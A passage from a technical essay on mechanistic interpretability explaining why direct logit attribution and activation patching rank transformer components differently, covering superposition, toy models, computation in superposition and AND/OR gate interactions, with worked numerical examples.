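# Superposition and the failure of linear attribution to capture nonlinear composition in transformers

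## How a transformer's output is divided among its parts, and how the parts are tested

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies most large language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, can divide a logit among the parts of the network with little computation. The logit is a sum to which each part contributes one term, so they can rank the parts by their terms. They can also test the parts directly by changing each one's activity and ranking them by how much the output changes. The two rankings often disagree. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than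 its vectors have dimensions. There are other possible reasons, and distinguishing among them requires care about what each method measures.

### The residual stream and the final projection

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that much of this research builds on. At every token position, the network keeps one long vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but it carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones.

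Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several parallel attention heads. A head multiplies the stream at the current and every earlier position by a matrix, which yields a short value vector per position (often 64 or 128 entries). It takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix to restore full width, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights, or attention pattern, come from a comparison between positions followed by a softmax, so they depend on the stream nonlinearly. The original transformer paper instead concatenates the averages from all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into blocks, one per head, and summing the heads' separate outputs gives the same result, so treating each head as a separate contributor involves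 no approximation.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works within a single position. One matrix maps the stream onto a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, and a second matrix maps the results back to the stream. The output is again a sum, with one term per neuron: the neuron's activation times a fixed vector. A component is any unit that adds a vector to the stream, whether a head, a neuron or a whole layer. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still often used in experiments, has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 components counting heads and MLP layers.

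After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits. It holds one column per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its column with the stream at the final position. Leaving aside a normalisation step, this gives

output score = output direction · (embedding + sum of component outputs)

or, in symbols, s = u · (e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ). A dot product distributes over addition, so s = u·e + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ, with one number for each component.

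The output direction u can be a single token's column, but analysts often prefer the difference of two columns. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of any raw logit has no bearing on the prediction, and taking a difference cancels that part. It also cancels effects that an analyst might care about. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which an earlier study by Wang and colleagues scored by the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". This score identifies components that favor one name over the other, but it assigns zero to a component that raises both names' logits equally because the next word ought to be a name.

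### The normalisation step

Before the unembedding, a transformer normalises the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything in this list except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can merge into the neighbouring weights. The score becomes

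s = w · (e + c₁ + … + cₙ) / σ + b

where w is the output direction with the gain and the mean subtraction folded in, and b is a constant. (Bias vectors inside the layers simply count as further terms.) The only nonlinear piece left is σ, which depends on the whole stream. But for a given input σ is a number that the forward pass has already produced. With that number held fixed, the equation is exact. It is exact after the fact, though. If one component had written something else, σ would have come out differently and every other term would have changed with it.

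Software reproduces the identity closely, but not always exactly. A worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also holds the denominator fixed, and its contributions add up to 0.04 more than the true logit difference of 4.31 between two tokens.

The fixed scale matters more when one reads the terms as measures of importance. *READ* (2026) studies a video classifier whose final normalisation has no bias, so the logit depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length. A component pointing exactly along the stream would lengthen it without changing the logit, yet would still receive a share of the sum. *READ* found that 32–44% of the readout direction lies along the stream, where the logit does not respond. Weighting the components by the gradient of the logit instead gives contributions that always sum to zero, because rescaling the stream does not change the logit. The terms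 that sum to the logit therefore do not describe its sensitivity, even at this last step, before any interaction between layers. The percentages come from one video model and may not hold for language models, but the geometry holds wherever the final normalisation only rescales the stream.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores component i by its term in the sum, w·cᵢ/σ. Much of the method's appeal is that one forward pass gives the scores of all components. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses DLA to look for the heads behind GPT-2 Small's mistakes on three-letter acronyms, where a large negative score marks a head that pushes the output away from the correct letter.

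A head's score can also be split by source token, because its output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Chughtai and colleagues did this for factual prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in the open model Pythia-2.8b. For some heads, the subject (the Colosseum) contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation (is in the country of). For others, the relation contributed more, and those heads raised the logits of many countries at once, largely regardless of the landmark. The correct answer had the highest logit because the separate contributions added up on it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits head contributions in the same way to compare how much two spans of a prompt add to a token's logit.

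The logit lens is an older method related to DLA. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as equivalent to setting the remaining layers' contributions to zero. If σ were the same throughout, the lens reading at a given layer would equal the sum of all DLA terms up to that layer, and the difference between two successive readings would be the DLA of the layer in between. In practice the lens computes a fresh σ at each layer, so the match is approximate. According to the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens shows at what depth the answer becomes visible, while DLA shows which component wrote it.

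The lens has known failures, and DLA shares at least some of them. Belrose and colleagues found cases in the BLOOM and OPT model families where the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's actual ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with a gap of 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model. Part of their explanation is that a network may represent the same feature with different directions at different depths. If so, projecting an early component's output onto the final output direction compares vectors that represent features differently. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) acknowledges a bias of this kind in its own projection scores for heads in early layers, and tests a variant with learned corrections.

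### Patching and ablation

Activation patching changes part of a run, whereas everything so far comes from observing a single, undisturbed one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method using a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

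In the first run the model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second it processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records the output. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Every later component then recomputes its output from the altered stream. The usual measure is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

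patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The effect is then 2/8, or 0.25. Repeating the patched run for each component ranks the components by effect.

This version, which restores a piece of a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, inserts one activation from the corrupted run, and measures how much this damages the output. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the model needs two heads together and neither is any use alone. Denoising misses both, because restoring one achieves nothing while the other is still corrupted, but noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If instead either head is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

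Patching also cannot detect effects that are the same on both prompts. Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few of those heads that draw on the relation and raise the logits of many countries at once, and performance did not drop on average. They reasonably conclude that these heads do not depend on the subject. The same heads have large DLA scores. The two results are consistent, since a head that writes the same vector on both prompts adds to the DLA score but not to the difference between the prompts.

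Ablation needs no second prompt, at least in its simpler forms. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. These can differ a great deal for a component that writes roughly the same vector on every input. Belrose and colleagues, writing about the logit lens, remark that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement value, because later parts of the network may have come to rely on the average output as a constant. Zero ablation takes that constant away and may do damage that has nothing to do with the task. Mean ablation leaves it in place and removes only what varies from input to input. A further variant, resample ablation, inserts the component's activation from another prompt in the dataset. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose it on the grounds that zeros and added noise push a model into states it does not normally enter,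 with misleading results. (Patching has weaknesses of its own, which bear on how far one can trust it as a reference.)

DLA also uses a replacement value, which is zero, because the term w·cᵢ/σ compares what the component wrote with writing nothing. To compare DLA fairly with a patching experiment, one should project the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs. Otherwise the two rankings can disagree only because their baselines differ.

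### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose an intervention changes a component's output from c to c′. The total effect is the change in the output score when all later components recompute in response. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every later component kept its original output and σ stayed fixed, which leaves only w·(c′ − c)/σ. The indirect effect is the part that travels through later components. The residual-stream identity holds in the original run and in the altered run, so subtracting one from the other gives

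total effect = direct effect + sum of the changes in later components' terms

plus a correction for any change in σ. Patching and ablation, in the forms described above, measure total effects. DLA measures a direct effect: it is the amount by which the score would fall if one zeroed the component and froze everything after it.

No component comes after the last MLP layer, so its direct and total effects agree apart from σ. For early components, the two effects can differ by any amount. The difference is clearest when components write at earlier tokens, because the identity sums only what they write at the final token and has no term for the rest. According to work that Chughtai and colleagues summarise, early MLP layers look up known facts about a subject and store them at the subject's last token, and attention heads later fetch them from there. DLA at the final token attributes the contribution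 of these facts to the attention heads.

A component's DLA share can also differ from the effect of removing it at a single position. Suppose the stream has only two entries, x and y, the embedding is zero, the score is x, and normalisation is ignored. Component A writes (1, 2). Component B, in a later layer, reads y and writes (1.5y, 0), which here is (3, 0). The score is 4, and DLA assigns 1 to A and 3 to B. Removing B lowers the score by 3, but removing A lowers it by 4, because y is then zero and B writes nothing. A therefore has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3, and it ranks below B by DLA but above B by removal. The two total effects sum to 7, more than the score, because the 3 points B writes depend on both components and are counted for each. This happens even though both components are linear and DLA's sum is correct.

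### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the common assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three features can fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading the activation vector along that feature's direction gives 1, but reading it along either of the other two gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

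A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference in this case and recovers all three values exactly. If two features are active at once, each at strength 1, the reading along each of their arrows is 0.5, and the function cannot correct that. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks that they trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store more of them at overlapping angles. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far the findings extend to real networks.

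There are reasons to expect something similar in language models. In their earlier paper on the transformer framework, Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 preceding neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, concludes from evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated features that a network does not divide naturally along its architectural parts. A component's DLA score may therefore combine several largely unrelated features, and some of the score may be interference if features unrelated to the answer happen to overlap with the output direction.

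### Comparing two rankings

Researchers commonly measure how well two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which replaces each score with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when a component's rank in one order does little to predict its rank in the other.

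A low ρ between DLA and patching does not by itself show why their rankings differ. In the example of A and B, the order flipped even though the two directions were perpendicular and there was no superposition, so a misranking does not require superposition. Superposition could still explain many of the misrankings in trained models, where the streams are crowded and the later layers are nonlinear. DLA ranks parts by direct effect, so the question is when and why that ranking differs from the ranking by total effect, and whether superposition is the reason.

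## Theory: what superposition does to a projection onto the output

DLA measures a component's output with a dot product, which is linear. Networks that use superposition handle the resulting interference by decoding their own vectors nonlinearly, but DLA has no nonlinear step. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses small networks to show why this difference matters.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with a separate neuron for every feature, and asked whether a narrower layer could hold the same values and give them back. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

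h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. To read the feature back as x′ᵢ, the network projects h onto that same direction, adds a learned bias bᵢ and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions. The diagonal entries measure how strongly the network stores each feature, and the off-diagonal entries measure the interference between pairs of features. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is a fixed weight for the importance of feature i.

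Without the ReLU, the loss takes roughly this form:

sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference, weighted by the importance of the feature whose reading it disturbs. Suppose a network has one dimension and two features of importance 1. With W = [1, 0] it stores only the first feature, and the loss is 1. With W = [1, −1] it stores both features in opposite directions. The first sum drops to 0, but the second rises to 2, so the total loss is 2. A linear network never achieves a lower loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

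With the ReLU back in place, the same arrangement gives h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, the two readings are ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both right, and the same holds for the second feature alone. Errors arise only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, the expected loss (with zero biases) is p²/3. Dedicating the dimension to one feature and guessing the average value of the other gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1 the two losses are about 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing the dimension is roughly nine times better. At p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.08, and sharing is worse.

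In larger networks, a negative bias can remove small positive interference as well. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement of features changes abruptly as sparsity and relative importance vary, both in trained networks and in closed-form calculations. In their networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features did. Many features can share a space because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into it grows exponentially with its dimension.

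Not every network uses that room. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference. For networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the estimate did not exceed the layer's actual number of neurons, which the paper tentatively attributes to a lack of sparsity in the inputs. The method depends on sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list), so any errors they make carry over into the estimate. Still, the argument that follows applies to a model only to the extent that its features are in superposition.

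### What the projection picks up

In the one-dimensional example, when only the second feature is active, projecting h onto the first feature's direction gives −x₂, but the ReLU makes the network's output for the first feature 0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by the fraction of the features' variance that a reader leaves unexplained. As the two features become sparser, this fraction approaches zero for a ReLU reader but stays at least one half for every linear reader. A linear reader receives only x₁ − x₂, so it cannot distinguish an increase in the first feature from a decrease in the second.

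DLA and the unembedding matrix are both linear, and the linear unembedding makes a transformer different from the toy model. A later MLP layer applies a nonlinear function that can filter out interference between features, but whatever the features add along the output direction goes into the logit unfiltered.

To see what this does to a component's score, suppose the component writes K features to the residual stream, with strengths a₁ to a_K along unit directions d₁ to d_K:

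c = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K

Using w for the output direction and σ for the fixed normalisation scale, as before, its DLA score is

w·c/σ = a₁(w·d₁)/σ + a₂(w·d₂)/σ + … + a_K(w·d_K)/σ

Some of these terms are intended, in the sense that training gave the direction its overlap with w because the overlap improves the prediction. A direction that raises the logit of "Paris" when the subject is the Eiffel Tower is an obvious case. Other terms are incidental. The component may write a feature such as "this name has appeared twice", which some later attention head uses, and the direction for that feature may happen to lie at 89 degrees to the "Paris" direction instead of 90. The score is therefore

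DLA score = intended terms + incidental terms

and the total does not reveal the split. In practice nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so an analyst cannot simply compute the two parts. The boundary is also somewhat blurred, since training may come to rely on an overlap that began as an accident.

The incidental term from one feature at unit strength is likely to be small, about 0.016 for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an output direction of length 1, and σ = 1. The squared entries of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/4,096. The vector's overlap with any fixed unit direction therefore typically has a size of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

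Suppose one component writes 100 features at unit strength, all for later layers, and a second writes only 0.1 along the output direction. The first component's 100 incidental terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. Its typical size is √100/64, or about 0.16. If the sum follows a normal distribution, the first component has the larger absolute score about 52% of the time. If the analyst ranks by signed score, counting only positive contributions as support for the token, the figure is about 26%. Under either ranking, a component with no intended effect on this token often ranks above one whose only function is to promote it.

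The estimate is the length of the component's output divided by the square root of the dimension, so the number of features matters only through its effect on that length. A hundred nearly perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length about 10, and one feature written at strength 10 would give the same typical projection. Components with large outputs are therefore the most exposed, and narrow models are worse off than wide ones. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the same component would score about 0.36.

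Superposition prevents the network from keeping every intermediate feature perpendicular to every output direction, which training could in principle achieve with few enough features. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the columns of the unembedding matrix alone outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream many times over. If those columns span the space, any nonzero vector that a component writes must change the logit of at least one token.

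The random estimate may be unreliable because training does not choose directions at random. In the toy model, the loss from interference is weighted by the importance of the disturbed feature, which suggests that training would most strongly reduce overlaps with outputs that matter often. The pressure to reduce other overlaps is weaker because the softmax partly plays the role of the ReLU. For example, raising the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million by 0.16 raises its probability to about 1.17 in a million, which adds almost nothing to the loss. This suggests that incidental terms are smaller than the estimate for common, plausible tokens and closer to it for rare ones, but only measurements on trained models can settle this.

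Averaging over prompts only partly removes the incidental terms that superposition adds to a projection. The overlap between a feature's direction and a given output direction is fixed in a trained model. The incidental terms tend to average out if different features are active on each prompt or the answer token changes. If the component writes the same features every time and the analyst always projects onto the same direction, more data does not reduce them.

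### Why the direct effect is still correct

The incidental part of a DLA score is a real effect on the output, though many accounts call it noise or an artefact of the method. If the 100-feature component adds 0.16 to the "Paris" logit, the logit is 0.16 higher because of that component. DLA gives the direct effect correctly, except that it holds σ fixed.

The toy model offers some evidence that such terms have consequences. In a network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on that feature alone. With superposition it also depends slightly on many others. Elhage and colleagues constructed small changes to the input that exploited these slight dependences, and the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them as superposition formed. (The link may not be a general one. Bereska and colleagues found that training networks to resist such attacks sometimes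 increased their measure of superposition.)

It is a mistake to infer a component's function from its score, and a separate mistake to infer its total effect. Suppose the 100-feature component has an incidental projection of −0.16, and a later layer uses one of its features to add 2 to the logit. Its direct effect is −0.16 and its total effect is 1.84. By signed DLA score, it appears to lower the token's logit slightly and ranks below the component that writes 0.1, although removing it would lower the logit about 18 times as much.

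If the later layers make no use of those 100 features on another prompt, the total effect is −0.16, exactly the DLA score. A patching experiment with the same baseline would give the same value, so DLA does not misrank the component in the sense of disagreeing with an intervention. The score still does not show what the component is for, because its features serve other contexts and affect this token only by accident.

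Incidental overlap with the output direction does not by itself make DLA disagree with patching, because it adds the same amount to the direct effect and the total effect. Superposition can widen the gap between the two effects only by changing what later components do. Explaining a low rank correlation between DLA and patching by superposition therefore also requires explaining what happens in the later layers.

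### What cancels between two prompts

Matched baselines matter more when features are crowded. Let a component write c on the clean prompt and c′ on the corrupted one, with feature k at strengths aₖ and a′ₖ. The projected difference is then

w·(c − c′)/σ = sum over k of (aₖ − a′ₖ)(w·dₖ)/σ

Every feature with the same strength on both prompts cancels out. For "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", these plausibly include features for English text, for position in the sentence, and for a place name coming next.

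Suppose that the component writes 100 features on each prompt, and that 90 of them are shared while the other 10 are unique to that prompt. The difference then contains 20 terms, with a typical total of √20/64, or about 0.07. The component's chance of outranking the one that writes 0.1 only on the clean prompt falls from 52% to about 15%. Ordinary DLA scores still contain the 90 shared terms, and those terms alone will cause some of the disagreement with patching.

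The cancellation also removes intended terms, such as those from heads that raise many countries' logits regardless of the landmark. Shared features can still matter indirectly, because they help determine whether a later neuron is above or below its threshold when it receives the features that differ.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Later layers have to compute with the features stored in superposition, and a network may do this computation in superposition too, evaluating more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example, in which small networks computed the absolute values of sparse inputs. Each absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but these networks could use the same neuron for several inputs.

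*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory for logical operations. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes "x₁ and x₂" as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and this method needs a neuron for each. The paper's alternative connects every neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features 3 and 7 then shows whether both are active. If 3 and 12 are active instead, a few of those neurons still fire because they are also connected to 12, but most do not, so the average stays near zero.

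When each feature arrives on its own input line, the number of neurons needed for this computation grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' single-layer theorem gives a width of roughly √m. Deep networks are harder because each layer passes on small errors, which can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers between the steps of logic to reduce interference, and show that a deep network of width d can then emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. These results assume that features are either on or off, with few on at once, and they describe growth rates for large networks, not the behaviour of any particular model.

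Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits in the other direction. For a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise "and" operations, they showed that the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′), and they gave a construction that comes close. Turned around, n neurons can compute on the order of n²/log n features at most. Merely representing features allows exponentially many. (Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons for all the pairs because theirs is one fixed circuit. The choice of which pair to read lies outside the network.)

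Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear reader to extract the "and" of any two features, even though nobody trained the layer to compute it and later layers need not use it. They conclude that finding a concept with a linear reader is weak evidence that a model uses the concept. The same caution applies to a projection onto the output direction. Hänni and colleagues also mention a follow-up experiment on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to an activation vector barely altered the output, and describe it as weak evidence that real networks clean up interference. If later layers discard small overlaps, a component's incidental features might have little indirect effect while still contributing directly to the logit.

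### Whether trained networks compute this way

A theoretical construction does not show that training would produce it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute every pairwise "and", with few enough neurons that it had to use them somewhat efficiently, and describes the circuits it learned as dense. However, the best-known trained example turned out to be doubtful.

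Braun and colleagues had proposed it in 2025: a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, and theirs did better. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. (They had announced the finding in a June 2025 post of the same title.) The network embedded its 100 inputs as random, nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Reading each input back along its own direction picked up a little of the others. The neurons therefore faced the target

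y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M comes from the overlaps between the embedding directions. It is interference of the same sort as in the toy model, and it had entered the training target by accident.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With a random M, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased, up to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level, which rules out the possibility that mixing only helps training find a good solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the network's full mechanism, which is why the title says "probably", but the experiment with M at zero is strong evidence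 that the network needs M to beat the naive loss.

The task itself does not prevent computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and replaced the squared-error loss with the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily. (Heimersheim is an author of both papers.) Under squared error, their network learned half of the functions and ignored the others. Under the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half had about 28 times the loss of the one it learned. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts both results in its account of the dispute. This is evidence that training can produce computation in superposition in a one-layer network when the loss favours it. It remains unknown whether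 language models, which have a different loss and many layers, do much of it.

The network from the fourth-power experiment also shows what one neuron's projection scores would look like in such a system. Each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. The output weights closely resemble the input weights, so a neuron that fires for one input also contributes to the outputs for the other inputs whose sets it belongs to, and its projections onto all these outputs are similar in size. The total at each wrong output stays fairly small only because most of the other active neurons don't contribute to it. The network also scales its correct outputs to about 81% of their proper value, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain as a way to limit this leakage. Superposition here therefore shrinks the intended terms as well as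 adding incidental ones. A similar problem may occur in the connections between features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

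## Theory: nonlinear composition and downstream bottlenecks

Incidental overlap adds equally to a component's direct and total effects, so any gap between the two must come from how later components process its output. The earlier example of two linear components had such a gap without superposition. When the later component is nonlinear, the gap also depends on which other inputs are present.

### An AND gate and an OR gate

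Let u, v and w be perpendicular unit vectors, with w as the output direction. Assume the embedding is zero and ignore normalisation. Component A writes a·u and component C writes c·v. A later component B reads the strengths a and c and writes ReLU(a + c − 1) along w. If a and c are each 0 or 1, B writes 1 only when both are 1, so it computes the logical "and".

With a = c = 1, the score is 1, and DLA assigns 0 to A, 0 to C and 1 to B. Zeroing B reduces the score to 0. Zeroing either A or C does too, because B then writes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Each component therefore has a total effect of 1, and these effects sum to 3 although the score is only 1. The effects of A and C are entirely indirect. A fourth component that writes 0.1 along w would rank above A and C by DLA but below them by ablation, even though no two features in this network overlap.

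Now suppose B writes min(1, a + c), which is the logical "or" for strengths of 0 and 1. A single neuron with a bias can compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − c). Zeroing A leaves B at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the score does not change, and the same is true for C. Zeroing both reduces the score to 0. DLA still assigns 0 to A and C and 1 to B, exactly matching the single ablations, even though the network needs at least one of A and C to produce its output. A high rank correlation between DLA and ablation therefore does not guarantee that either method has found the components that matter.

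What separates the two gates is the effect of removing both inputs. A linear B, which simply writes a + c, gives a third pattern:

| B writes | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing C | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(a + c − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, a + c) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The joint effect equals the sum of the single effects for the linear reader, falls short of it for the AND gate and exceeds it for the OR gate. DLA cannot express this difference, because its score for a set of components is always the sum of their separate scores. (The comparison only works for components that don't feed each other. If A feeds C, zeroing both can have less effect than the sum even in a linear network, because zeroing C also discards whatever A had contributed to it.)

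*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three patterns to classify connections, and calls the linear one an ADDER gate. Noising misses the inputs of OR gates and denoising misses those of AND gates, so a connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. In the language models studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) likewise suggests that AND structures arise where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads duplicate each other.

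Automatic searches also fail on OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ran three search methods on it. One method tries removing each connection in turn and discards those that barely affect the output. It discarded the first head it tried, because the other was enough to activate the gate, and then had to keep the other. A second method also found only one head, and the third, which relies on gradients, found neither.

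Real neurons are rarely pure gates. If B writes ReLU(a + c − 0.5), the score is 1.5. Removing either input lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 1.5, which lies between the AND and the ADDER. Whether the effects add also depends on the size of the change. In the AND gate, lowering a and c by 0.2 each reduces the score by 0.2 separately and 0.4 together, so the gate behaves like an adder. Lowering them by 0.6 each reduces it by 0.6 separately but only 1 together, because B's output cannot fall below zero. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, set the limit of a linear description at the point where the effects of small changes stop being additive, and they found a limited range of additive behaviour in GPT-2-style models. Ablating a whole component may well fall outside that range.

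The choice of ablation has a similar influence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the same signal. Suppose each feature is present on half of all prompts, so that mean ablation sets its strength to 0.5. In the AND gate, each single ablation then lowers the output by 0.5 and the joint ablation lowers it by 1, as for a linear reader. In the OR gate, the joint ablation leaves the output unchanged, since min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) is still 1, so even a joint test can miss redundancy if it leaves enough of the signal in place.

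### What an overlap of 0.2 adds

Suppose we tilt u towards w in the AND gate until u·w = 0.2, keeping v perpendicular to both. B still reads a and c correctly, because nothing has written along w by that point. The score rises to 1.2, and DLA gives A 0.2, C 0 and B 1. Zeroing A removes both its own 0.2 and B's 1, so its total effect is 1.2, while the total effects of C and B stay at 1.

A's DLA score and its total effect have both risen by 0.2, so the gap between them is still 1. If the overlap were −0.2, DLA would assign −0.2 to A, even though zeroing A would lower the score by 0.8. The AND gate causes the gap, while superposition makes the sign misleading in this case.

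Overlap at the input of a later component can change the gap itself. Suppose u is again perpendicular to w, and a new component D writes an unrelated feature along a direction that is perpendicular to v and w but has an overlap of −0.2 with u. B now reads 0.8 from A's direction instead of 1, and writes 0.8. Zeroing D raises the score by 0.2, although D's DLA score is 0. On a prompt where c = 0, B is below its threshold, so D has no effect. If the overlap were +0.2, D would push B above the threshold on that prompt and make it write 0.2 in error.

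Sharing neurons among many functions makes this dependence on context stronger. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a neuron that helps to compute "x₁ and x₂" also reads other features, so its input is

(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (sum of the other connected features)

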